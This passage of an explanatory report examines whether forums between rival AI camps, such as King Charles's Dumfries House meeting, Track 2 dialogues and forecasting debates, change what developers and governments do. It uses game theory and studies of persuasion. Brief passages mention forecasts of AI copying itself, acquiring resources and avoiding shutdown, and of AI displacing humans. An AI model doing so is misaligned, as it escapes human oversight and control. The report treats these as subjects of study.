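# Forums where AI's rival camps meet, and whether they change what developers and governments do

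## What are these forums, and how would we know that one worked?

On 4 December 2026 King Charles III received representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and other technology companies at Buckingham Palace to mark the publication of ten principles for artificial intelligence. The principles grew out of a meeting the King hosted in September at Dumfries House in Scotland and confidential talks afterwards, according to *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) by the Ditchley Foundation, the charity that ran the talks.

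The Dumfries House meeting was a forum, or convening, which is an arranged meeting or series of meetings between people from opposed or competing camps. Governments, foundations, scientists and companies have organised many forums on AI, hoping that people who disagree about its risks, or who compete to build it, will act differently after talking to each other. It is harder to tell whether they do than whether the talks went well.

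### Kinds of forum

Diplomats classify talks by the authority of the participants. In Track 1 talks, officials speak for their governments. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two countries held such talks on AI in September 2026. Track 2 talks are between private individuals, such as academics or retired officials, who have access to decision-makers but no authority to commit them. *Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023), a review of evidence for the United States Institute of Peace, reports that these groups typically have 15 to 20 people. Track 1.5 talks mix private individuals with officials who attend in a personal capacity.

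The border between Track 1.5 and Track 2 is blurry in practice. Founders Pledge, which advises donors and has supported several US–China dialogues, interviewed organisers for its *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*. The organisers said both sides expect participants to brief their own governments afterwards, even when no official attended.

The term "track two" comes from *Foreign Policy According to Freud* (Davidson and Montville, 1981), an article on what Americans and Russians could usefully discuss outside official channels. Its definition began with "unofficial, non-structured interaction" and assumed that goodwill and reasonableness can ease a conflict. Joseph Montville, then at the US State Department, tightened the definition in 1987. As he recalls in *Track Two Diplomacy*, the later version made plain that unofficial talks are no substitute for official ones. Under that definition,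 they help leaders by exploring solutions out of public view, without formal bargaining, and by preparing public opinion so that a leader can take risks for peace more safely. The "non-structured" part is now dated, since Fisher and colleagues count structured interaction, usually under a skilled and impartial third party, among the common features of dialogue.

Other labels describe the form of an event and can apply across tracks. A summit brings ministers or heads of government together in public view, often with company leaders, and usually ends in a declaration. A multi-stakeholder initiative is a standing body, with members and rules, in which companies and civil society, sometimes with governments, set or oversee standards. A private retreat brings a small group of guests to a secluded place. The guest list for Dumfries House included about 30 AI leaders, according to a Politico report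 cited in *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for* (Stan, 2026). One kind of forum can contribute to another. Before Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the Ditchley Foundation and Berkeley convened a preliminary discussion that included Chinese participants.

The track labels fit companies badly. A chief executive holds no public office but can often commit a firm, whereas a Track 2 academic cannot commit a government. The guests at Dumfries House included Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, DeepMind's chair, Demis Hassabis, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to BNN Bloomberg's *King Charles meets artificial intelligence leaders as safety concerns swirl* (2026). They differed a good deal in their power to make commitments, and King Charles, the host, could not bind any of them.

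Some organisers want dialogues to produce proposals that officials can adopt, while others want to build trust between the participants, so a dialogue that ends without a communiqué has not necessarily failed. Fisher and colleagues report that in a survey of more than 100 dialogue projects funded by the Institute of Peace, over 30 percent aimed to write proposals and more than half aimed to build trust.

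### The camps that meet over AI

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, want to stay ahead of one another, but their leaders also ask for common rules. In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to set them, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). By mid-September Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that AI development needs to slow down, as ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). That month executives of several companies also promised to "self-police", in the words of Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*. Several outside experts interviewed for PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought that the two companies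 were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, though a company can do both and still be sincerely worried.

Rival governments, above all those of the United States and China, want AI's economic and military gains and fear that the other side will get them if they hold back. Governments outside that rivalry want a say in how it ends. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to have world leaders ratify a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026).

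Three more camps shared a stage at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center in November 2025, under the names "safetyist", "accelerationist" and "skeptic". *AI Triad*, an account of the event from the student-run platform The Conf, records what each speaker wanted:

- Brian McGrail, of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, spoke for people who fear catastrophe. He argued that even a 10% chance of it justifies precautions, much as it would justify staying off a plane. He wanted developers to disclose more, admit outside auditors and test models before release.
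- Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, spoke for fast development. He thought AI might open an age in which the economy grows by 20% a year.
- Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, spoke for critics of present harms and corporate power. She objected that the current path concentrates power in a few giant firms, and she wanted to change the structure of the market and the direction of research.

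Their positions overlapped. McGrail accepted much of Crawford's forecast and shared Kak's worry about concentration. Kak also asked whether well-meant interventions might entrench the big companies further, which gives her camp a reason to distrust any forum where those companies are the main guests.

The catastrophe camp also includes scientists, some of whom meet across the geopolitical divide. At a Track 2 meeting in Venice in 2024, Chinese and Western researchers asked states to make developers demonstrate that their systems will not cross agreed red lines. Gardels writes in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* that they also proposed funds for independent safety research that would eventually equal a third of AI research and development spending.

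### From attendance to lasting conduct

A forum can succeed at one stage and fail at the next, so it helps to judge each stage separately. Dalia Dassa Kaye, who studied unofficial security talks in the Middle East and South Asia, used three stages in the Clingendael Institute's *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy* (2005): participants absorb new ideas, make them their own, and turn them into policy. Kaye's *Talking to the Enemy*, a book-length comparison of the two regions, also separates the effect on participants from the effect on official policy. Researchers call the movement of ideas from participants to the institutions that decide "transfer". A longer list of stages is more useful for AI, where promises and commercial pressure matter so much.

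| Link | What would show it | What can pass for it |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | People with power to decide come, from more than one camp | Deputies come, or guests who already agree |
| Changed belief | A participant argues differently at home, months later | Good manners at dinner |
| Joint statement | Rivals put their names to one text | The text fits everybody's existing policy |
| Specific commitment | A named party promises a checkable act by a date | A promise to "work towards" something |
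| Changed conduct | Testing, spending or releases differ from before | A step that the party had already planned |
| Conduct that lasts under pressure | The party keeps its word when doing so costs money or a lead | Compliance while compliance is cheap |

The order is not strict. A company may sign and comply because it fears bad publicity, even though its leaders' beliefs haven't changed. A dialogue may also change participants' minds without leading to any publication.

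The King's initiative has so far drawn participants and produced a statement. The September meeting ended without commitments, as Stan (2026) reported in *We will not lose control of our destiny*. The December text includes the view that prudence at the frontier is common sense, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), but this sets no threshold that an outsider could check. The Ditchley Foundation describes the principles as a frame for judging choices and says they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system.

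An invented case shows where a more ambitious forum can fail. A foundation invites the heads of three rival developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, to spend a weekend discussing how to test models before release. Cedar declines. Alder's chief executive, who had thought outside testers waste time, becomes convinced that they catch things her own staff miss, and tells her board so. Alder and Birch then issue a statement that independent testing is essential and that testers should get "adequate time" with every new model. An early draft specified thirty days, but Birch's lawyers changed it. In spring Alder gives testers three weeks instead of its usual two, and the foundation's annual report lists the extra week as a result of the forum. When Cedar releases a strong model in summer, Alder fears losing customers and rushes out a competing model after four days of outside testing.

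The weekend had two of the three right guests, and it produced a real change of mind and a joint statement. But the specific commitment was dropped during drafting, and the better conduct lasted for one release. Even the extra week may not have resulted from the weekend, because Alder's safety team might have budgeted for it a month before the invitation arrived.

### Why proof is hard

That last doubt is the problem of the counterfactual, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the meeting. Founders Pledge gives an example from the Cold War. In 1967 Henry Kissinger travelled to Prague through his contacts in Pugwash, the international scientists' conferences on nuclear weapons, and learned there that Moscow feared a rapprochement between Washington and Beijing. He later helped bring one about as national security adviser. Founders Pledge does not confidently credit Pugwash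 with this, because Kissinger knew his balance-of-power history and any adviser might have seen the same opportunity.

AI forums are also hard to judge because of who attends. People who accept an invitation to discuss restraint are more likely than others to favour it already, so their later restraint is little evidence that the forum worked. The same bias affects statistics on unofficial talks. Founders Pledge cites an estimate by the political scientist Tobias Böhmelt that official mediation combined with unofficial talks is about 1.2 times as effective as official mediation alone. It rightly treats the figure as weak evidence, because adversaries who allow unofficial talks may already be more inclined to settle.

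Timing also makes a forum's effect hard to judge, because hosts tend to call meetings when change is already under way. Before the King's guests reached Scotland, an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning about the technology and Amodei had answered with an essay, as BNN Bloomberg recounts. The day before the meeting, ABC News published its report of the rivals' agreement on slowing down. The afternoon at Dumfries House was therefore only one of several possible causes of any caution the companies showed that autumn. Fisher and colleagues cite David Capie's work on Southeast Asian dialogues, which argues that transfer is most likely when decision-makers are looking for new ideas in a time of change. If Capie is right, the times when forums do the most good are also the times when their effect is hardest to separate from other causes.

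Secrecy also makes it harder to tell whether a forum worked. Many forums apply the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they heard but may not reveal who said it or who attended. The rule can make people franker, but it also keeps outsiders from learning who conceded what. Much of the remaining testimony comes from organisers, who have donors and reputations to think of. Nathan Gardels, who described the Venice statement as the "first-ever consensus" of its kind, co-founded the institute in whose building the meeting was held. He may be right about the statement's importance, but he has a stake in how it is seen. Founders Pledge, which itself funds dialogues, concedes that self-promotion makes some of the field's historical claims hard to evaluate.

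### Evidence that can still help

Archives are the best way to study influence that was secret at the time. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista used them to trace how ideas moved from scientists' foreign contacts into Soviet decisions, which is much stronger evidence than a participant's memory of having been persuasive. But governments often keep such files closed for decades, and private AI companies may never open theirs.

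Dated drafts and earlier policy papers can settle smaller questions sooner. In the invented case, a draft containing "thirty days" would show what the weekend nearly achieved, and Alder's budget would show that the extra week predated the weekend. Public documents can also help. The heads of three leading developers asked for common rules in June 2026, so that request cannot have begun at the September meeting in Scotland.

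Another test is to compare participants with those who stayed away. If Cedar, which declined the invitation, also lengthened its testing that spring, the weekend looks like a poor explanation for Alder's extra week. The test is imperfect because companies that stay away differ from those that come, and a widely reported statement can put pressure on absentees too. Researchers can also compare one forum with another. Esra Cuhadar did this with four Israeli–Palestinian Track 2 processes, controlling for the nature of the conflict and the method of dialogue. According to a summary by Fisher and colleagues, she found that transfer was difficult when ideas reached the decision-makers of only one side, or when leaders were unwilling to press them in negotiations. Most other research on transfer consists of single case studies, which cannot separate causes in this way.

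Scoring compliance suits the later links of the chain. An assessor decides in advance what would count as keeping each promise, then scores every company against public evidence. Preferably, the assessor does this more than once and includes companies that promised nothing. Promises must be specific enough to score, such as "thirty days" rather than "adequate time". A high score shows only that a company did what it said. To credit the forum, the assessor also needs a score from before the meeting.

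## How could talk change what rivals do, and do minds change?

Talk can change what people at companies and ministries do in only a few ways. Participants may come to expect restraint from a rival, accept a new fact about the technology, or trust one another personally. A forum may also strengthen people inside an institution who already wanted a change, or draw out a public promise that would be damaging to break. Researchers have tested these routes unevenly, mostly on students, volunteers and forecasters, and hardly ever on the people who run AI companies.

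### Reassurance between rivals

Alder and Birch, the invented developers from the weekend retreat, must each choose between restraint (six extra months of safety testing) and racing ahead. Each would rather they both restrain than both race, but a company that restrains alone loses its customers to the other. The table shows Alder's payoff in each case, in arbitrary units, and Birch's payoffs mirror these.

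| | Birch restrains | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder restrains | 4 | 0 |
| Alder races | 3 | 2 |

Economists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could leave to catch a hare.

Alder's best choice depends on the probability, p, that Birch will show restraint. Restraint gives Alder 4 with probability p and 0 otherwise, an average of 4p. Racing gives 3 with probability p and 2 otherwise, which averages 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is better only if 4p is greater than 2 + p, so p must exceed 2/3. If each company puts the other's chance of restraint at 60%, both race and get 2, though each would have got 4 if both had shown restraint. If a weekend of talks raises both estimates to 70%, both show restraint, even though neither has become more public-spirited or changed its mind about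 AI.

Suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the first company to build a much stronger model could keep the market. Racing is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, and restraint would be better only if p exceeded 2. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, Alder races even when Alder is sure that Birch will hold back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which no assurance from Birch can persuade Alder to hold back.

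Outsiders can't easily tell which game real companies are playing. In September 2026, Amodei and Altman agreed that AI development needs to slow down. Players of the first game would say that, but players of the second would have reason to say it too.

More rivals make reassurance harder. Suppose Alder benefits from restraint only if every competitor also shows restraint, and the competitors decide independently. With two competitors, Alder must think each is about 82% likely to show restraint before the chance that both do passes 2/3. With four, the required likelihood for each rises to about 90%. One serious rival who declines the invitation can therefore undo much of the reassurance among those who attend.

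Robert Aumann, a game theorist, raised a more basic objection in 1990. If Alder secretly plans to race, it gets 3 when Birch restrains and only 2 when Birch races. So Alder will promise restraint whatever it plans to do, because it always gains if Birch restrains. Aumann concluded that an agreement to cooperate in such a game "conveys no information about what the players will do". Economists call such promises "cheap talk" because they bind nobody and making them doesn't change the payoffs.

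One reply to Aumann is that if Alder expects Birch to believe the promise, Alder does best by keeping it, since joint restraint is worth 4 to Alder and racing against a trusting Birch is worth only 3. Both views are internally consistent, so theory alone isn't enough to decide between them.

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this with 252 people in Barcelona, nearly all students. They played ten rounds with anonymous, changing partners. In some sessions, one player in each pair first sent the other a note saying which move the sender planned to make. In the game with the same 2/3 threshold as the table above, both players cooperated in 21% of rounds without notes and 84% with them. Notes worked about as well in two other versions, where cooperation required more confidence in the partner. Across all three games, senders said they would cooperate 95% of the time, and they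 did so in 94% of those cases.

The same study included a prisoner's dilemma, built like the version of the table with a 5 in it. In that game, 79% of senders announced that they would cooperate, but only about one in ten of them did. The receivers were not fooled, and both players cooperated in 2 of 90 rounds. So written promises worked only where a sender who expected to be believed was better off keeping them.

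The economist Joseph Farrell had suggested that Aumann's objection would hold if a player chose a move before a message. Charness tested this by having senders commit to a move before they wrote the note, and found more support for the objection. Both players cooperated in 38% of rounds, against 86% when the note came first. However, some groups cooperated almost always and others almost never, and on the strictest statistical test the results did not differ significantly from those without notes. A developer that has booked the computing power for its next model before it arrives at a forum is in much the same position as these senders, so its assurances deserve less weight than those of a company whose plans are still open.

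Other experiments found weaker effects. In one that Charness describes, both players sent messages. They announced cooperation 81% of the time but chose it only 42% of the time, compared with 19% without messages. When Charness used the same payoffs with one-way written notes, both players cooperated in 84% of rounds. The way people communicate evidently matters, although the two groups of students may also have differed.

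All this evidence comes from games in which participants earned about ten dollars. Players made each move by choosing a letter on a form, and they saw the result at the end of the round. By contrast, a developer's restraint takes months and is hard to observe from outside, and the company can abandon it quietly. To reassure each other, AI companies probably need to back their promises with some means of checking them, such as access for outside testers.

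### Persuasion on facts

Persuasion could change the companies' payoffs, which reassurance cannot do. Suppose that, in the version where racing alone is worth 5, both companies become convinced that any race causes damage that lowers each one's payoff by 2, whoever starts it. Racing alone is then worth 3, a joint race 0, and restraint against a racing rival −2, while mutual restraint is still worth 4. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 6p − 2 on average and racing 3p, so restraint is better once p exceeds 2/3. Fear of the technology has made assurances useful in a game where they could not help before. Alder still won't stop alone, though, because its restraint does not prevent the damage if Birch races.

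The best evidence on whether argument can change beliefs about AI risk comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 169 specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, estimated the chances of disaster from AI, nuclear weapons and disease. The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments.

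The two groups were furthest apart on AI. The median AI specialist gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), also reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

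Participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format. One doubted that people could discuss such complex topics well in comment threads, where they write at different times. Another often waited more than a week for feedback and felt no connection with a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Better conversation might therefore have worked.

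The institute tested that possibility in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a method in which opponents must describe each other's views fairly and look together for evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reported the results, and a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in 2025. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were worried about AI. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried specialist 31. They read background material, argued online and met an opponent by video every two weeks, usually with a moderator. On the calls, each had to summarise the other's position.

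The table gives the two groups' median answers. "Existential catastrophe" here means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover.

| Question | Sceptics | Worried |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after eight weeks | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
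| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Even the small convergence had little to do with the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three said outside events were the reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously than these three had expected. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

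Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result either. They also mostly agreed about whether powerful AI would come. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people in every field, how often AI systems would develop goals that threaten humanity, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

The researchers found different habits of thought behind these differences. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps, and wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. The worried group gave theoretical arguments more weight and started from the history of species, in which the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD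 on AI debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the disagreement into premises about definitions, facts, causes and morals. It notes that the divide persists although both camps want to avoid catastrophe.

The participants also searched for "cruxes", questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their estimates the most. They and the researchers came up with about 250 candidates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worrier from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The two groups also tended to worry about different unknowns, so research that settled a question for one side would often not change the other side's view.

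These studies were a hard test of whether talk changes minds, because the institute deliberately chose people who disagreed strongly and had already thought about the subject, and asked them about an event that might be decades away. Scholars report more change when they argue over questions that an experiment can settle. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed researchers who had worked with an opponent on such questions. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers that the survey classed as complicated. These self-reports probably overstate the change a little, since people who spent months on a project like to think that someone learned from it.

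Newcomers to the subject are easier to persuade than experts. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard event. It opened with a talk of about 13 minutes on the case that advanced AI could cause human extinction, followed by a longer conversation that included counterarguments. Among 15 people who had heard little about the subject before, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. None of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered theirs. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study, and the audience had chosen to come. The second survey directly followed the event, so nobody knows whether the change lasted. Still, the pattern fits the institute's findings and suggests that a forum may persuade a minister who is new to AI more easily than the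 head of an AI company, and that the choice of first speaker matters a good deal.

### What events did to the forecasts

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against what had happened. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, though the specialists, who were the more worried group, came closer. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, and that accuracy had no clear relation to a person's views on long-term risk. The results therefore gave each side little reason to defer to the other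 about the end of the century.

The institute now also runs a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which reports the first results, attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Most forecasts were of far slower progress than heads of AI companies implied when they warned that superintelligence was close.

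Nine months of AI progress then brought experts and superforecasters closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that asked both groups to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale of technological importance where credit cards rank 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap from 0.36 to 0.17. Eight weeks of organised argument about extinction produced much less convergence, but the two results are not strictly comparable because the question about AI's impact is milder.

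The groups were also close on several nearer dangers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The experts' forecasts of larger disasters depended on the speed of AI progress. They gave a 2% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress was slow, and a 10% chance if it was rapid.

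Some of the people with the most power over AI are more alarmed than the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts the experts' estimate of a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 with Amodei's 25%, which it describes as a chance of human extinction within the next few decades. A chief executive who holds such a view and still builds frontier models already believes the risk is serious, so a forum would add little by trying to persuade him of it. He may care more about what his rivals will do.

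### Agreement without conversion

People who disagree on a forecast may still agree on what to do. One of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration thought that a 1% chance of AI killing most of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. If many people think this way, a forum can look for measures that make sense under all its participants' forecasts, without trying to change those forecasts.

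The essay *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in *Asterisk* magazine in November 2025, did this in public. It brought together two groups of writers who had published widely read and sharply opposed texts that spring. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, described a future in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that AI would spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did.

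Neither side gave up its forecast. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until something much more general and capable arrived, and that such a system would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. Both could accept this without agreeing on whether or when such a system would arrive. They also agreed that nobody has solved how to make AI reliably follow human intentions, that AI should not control critical systems, and that developers should be more open and accept audits. Both thought governments should build up their own expertise and watch for a company that secretly uses AI to speed up AI research.

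The essay shows that people can agree on a list of policies without sharing a view of the future. But its writers had an easier task than a government or company would have. None of them ran a frontier developer, and they gave up nothing by supporting audits. They could also leave open how much testing is enough, the same question on which the invented statement by Alder and Birch was vague.

### Personal trust

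Many dialogues aim to build trust. Psychologists have studied contact between opponents mainly as a remedy for prejudice. *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp, 2006) pooled 515 studies of contact between groups such as races, nationalities, and disabled and non-disabled people. More contact went with less prejudice in 94% of the samples. The average correlation was modest, at about −0.21, but its direction was unusually consistent.

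Many of those studies could not separate cause from effect, since tolerant people may seek out more contact. *The Contact Hypothesis Re-evaluated* (Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green, 2019) therefore included only experiments that assigned people to contact at random and measured the outcome after a delay. Only 27 studies qualified. In these, contact usually reduced prejudice, but the effect was much weaker for racial and ethnic prejudice, and none tested it among older adults. The researchers concluded that the evidence could not yet reliably guide policy.

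Reducing prejudice is very different from changing how AI rivals behave. A student who dislikes a group may have little reason to keep disliking it after finding its members pleasant, but an executive who comes to like a competitor may still be right that the competitor's company will race. Rival AI chiefs also already know each other. Amodei, for example, worked under Altman at OpenAI before leaving to found Anthropic. Trust between two leaders is also lost when one of them leaves office.

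Contact may do more to help people understand a rival's situation than to make them like him. Someone who has talked frankly with a rival knows better which of the rival's constraints are real, and whom to call if a dangerous model escapes control. In the game, that knowledge would improve the estimate of p. But the new estimate may be lower than the old one, and honest contact would then make restraint less likely.

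### When discussion pushes people apart

Discussion can also harden views. In *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that people who already lean one way usually lean further that way after talking to each other. They hear mostly arguments for their own side, and they adjust their positions to keep the group's good opinion. In a Colorado experiment by Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie, about 60 citizens discussed climate policy, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups. The groups from liberal Boulder generally became more liberal, and those from conservative Colorado Springs more conservative. Members' views also became more alike within each group.

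This is a reason to be careful with retreats that gather only safety researchers or only company executives. Everyone may leave more confident, which can feel like progress.

Rules and moderators seem to make discussion less polarizing. In 2019 the organisers of America in One Room brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend. The participants received balanced briefing papers, talked in mixed groups with trained moderators, and questioned experts from different sides. James Fishkin and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, found that Republicans and Democrats moved closer on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply. Mixed groups may not be essential. Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä (2015), in *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?*, had like-minded Finns discuss immigration with information,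 rules and a moderator, and the groups did not become more extreme.

The forecasting studies give reason to be less optimistic. The adversarial collaboration brought the two sides together and gave them reading, moderators and experts to question, but they barely changed their estimates. One likely difference is that many of the voters in 2019 were giving opinions on policies they had never studied, whereas the forecasters were defending estimates they had already worked out and explained in writing.

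### From volunteers to executives and officials

Joshua Kertzer, in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), pooled experiments run on both leaders and ordinary people, and found that the two usually responded in similar ways. Their positions differ more than their reasoning does. A voter at a deliberation weekend can change her mind without having to answer to anyone for it. A chief executive has to consider investors, staff who chose the company for its mission, and a record of public statements. An official has a minister and an agreed line. Either can be persuaded in private and still act as before.

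The Harvard survey and the forecasting studies both suggest that people who know a subject well are hard to persuade, and AI executives know theirs very well. But executives and officials, unlike student volunteers, may learn at a forum about the plans of the people whose choices most affect their own. Reassurance may therefore carry over to them better than persuasion does, though nobody has run the experiment on real developers.

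### Allies inside an institution

A forum can also matter without changing the average opinion. Suppose a company's board is split four to three against a longer testing period. If a forum changes the mind of one of the four, the decision flips, even though the other six have not changed theirs. A study that measured only the median belief would record no change. So the small movements in the forecasting studies do not rule out large effects on decisions, provided the forum reaches someone whose vote can change the outcome.

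Talk may change what a rival does without changing anyone's mind, by strengthening someone there who already agrees. A safety manager who has wanted longer tests for years can come back from a meeting and tell colleagues that two competitors run them, and name a contact who will explain how. Scientists played this role inside governments during the Cold War, as Evangelista's archival work on the Soviet Union shows. The evidence is thinner for AI companies, because outsiders see little of their internal arguments.

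The adversarial collaboration offers one indirect sign that allies can help change people's minds. When participants rated possible cruxes, one of the most informative for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk over time. Rosenberg and colleagues thought participants were more likely to treat such a change as a sign of new evidence than simply to conform. Either way, a sceptic may listen more closely to another sceptic who has changed her mind than to the most articulate opponent. An organiser who wants to influence a company might therefore do better to invite a respected doubter from its staff than its most convinced safety advocate, who has probably made the case there many times.

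This route can fail because people who come back from a forum with an opponent's arguments can look as though they have changed sides, and their colleagues may stop listening. Transfer could also be one-sided between rival developers, as Cuhadar found in Israeli–Palestinian dialogues, if an ally won the argument at one company but not at the other.

### Promises that cost something to break

The last route gives talk consequences. If breaking a promise brings bad press, angry staff or trouble with regulators, the promise changes the payoffs, and Aumann's objection is much weaker.

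Evidence that audiences punish broken promises comes mainly from politics. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz surveyed Americans about different versions of an invented foreign crisis. Respondents judged a president more harshly for threatening to use force and then backing down than for staying out from the start. But real voters have other issues to consider besides a single crisis. Customers of an AI company may care even less whether it kept a promise about testing, as long as the new model is good. Employees may be the more important audience, because they are hard to replace and often care about safety.

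The penalty for breaking a promise must be large enough to make racing alone worth less than joint restraint, which is worth 4. In the version of the game where racing alone is worth 5, losing 2 points of reputation for breaking a promise that the rival keeps would reduce that to 3. The companies would then be back in the stag hunt, where restraint is the better choice if p exceeds 2/3, so each would still need reassurance that the other will keep its promise. A penalty of half a point would be too small, since racing alone would still be worth 4.5.

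A promise that holds whatever the rival does is stronger. Suppose Alder loses 2 points every time it races, even in reply to a racing Birch. If Birch holds back, Alder gets 3 by racing and 4 by restraint. If Birch races, Alder gets 0 either way, so restraint is never the worse choice. But few companies would sign such a promise, because it would leave them with nothing if their rival raced. They prefer to promise restraint only if others do the same. A conditional promise is easier to sign but also easier to escape, because each company can say the other broke the condition first, and nobody can prove otherwise without outside inspection.

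## What did the Cold War and Asilomar meetings achieve?

Disagreement over inspection was the main obstacle to a complete ban on nuclear tests in the late 1950s and early 1960s. American and Soviet scientists worked on the problem at unofficial meetings, which organisers of AI talks now often take as their model. Gardels says those meetings influenced the treaties that limited nuclear tests, the spread of nuclear weapons and missile defences, as well as the conventions against chemical and biological weapons. He presents the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which met in Venice, as a similar effort. The evidence suggests the scientists' meetings had less influence than Gardels claims, and it is strongest for missile defence.

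### How Pugwash began and who came

On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out the Russell–Einstein Manifesto in London. He and ten scientists had signed it, including Albert Einstein, who had died that April. It warned that the hydrogen bomb endangered humanity and called on scientists to meet and discuss what to do. The meeting took two years to arrange, partly because the organisers wanted a politically balanced group, according to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*. In July 1957, 22 scientists, four of them Soviet, met in the Nova Scotian village of Pugwash. The businessman Cyrus Eaton, who was born there, lent his house and paid for the meeting.

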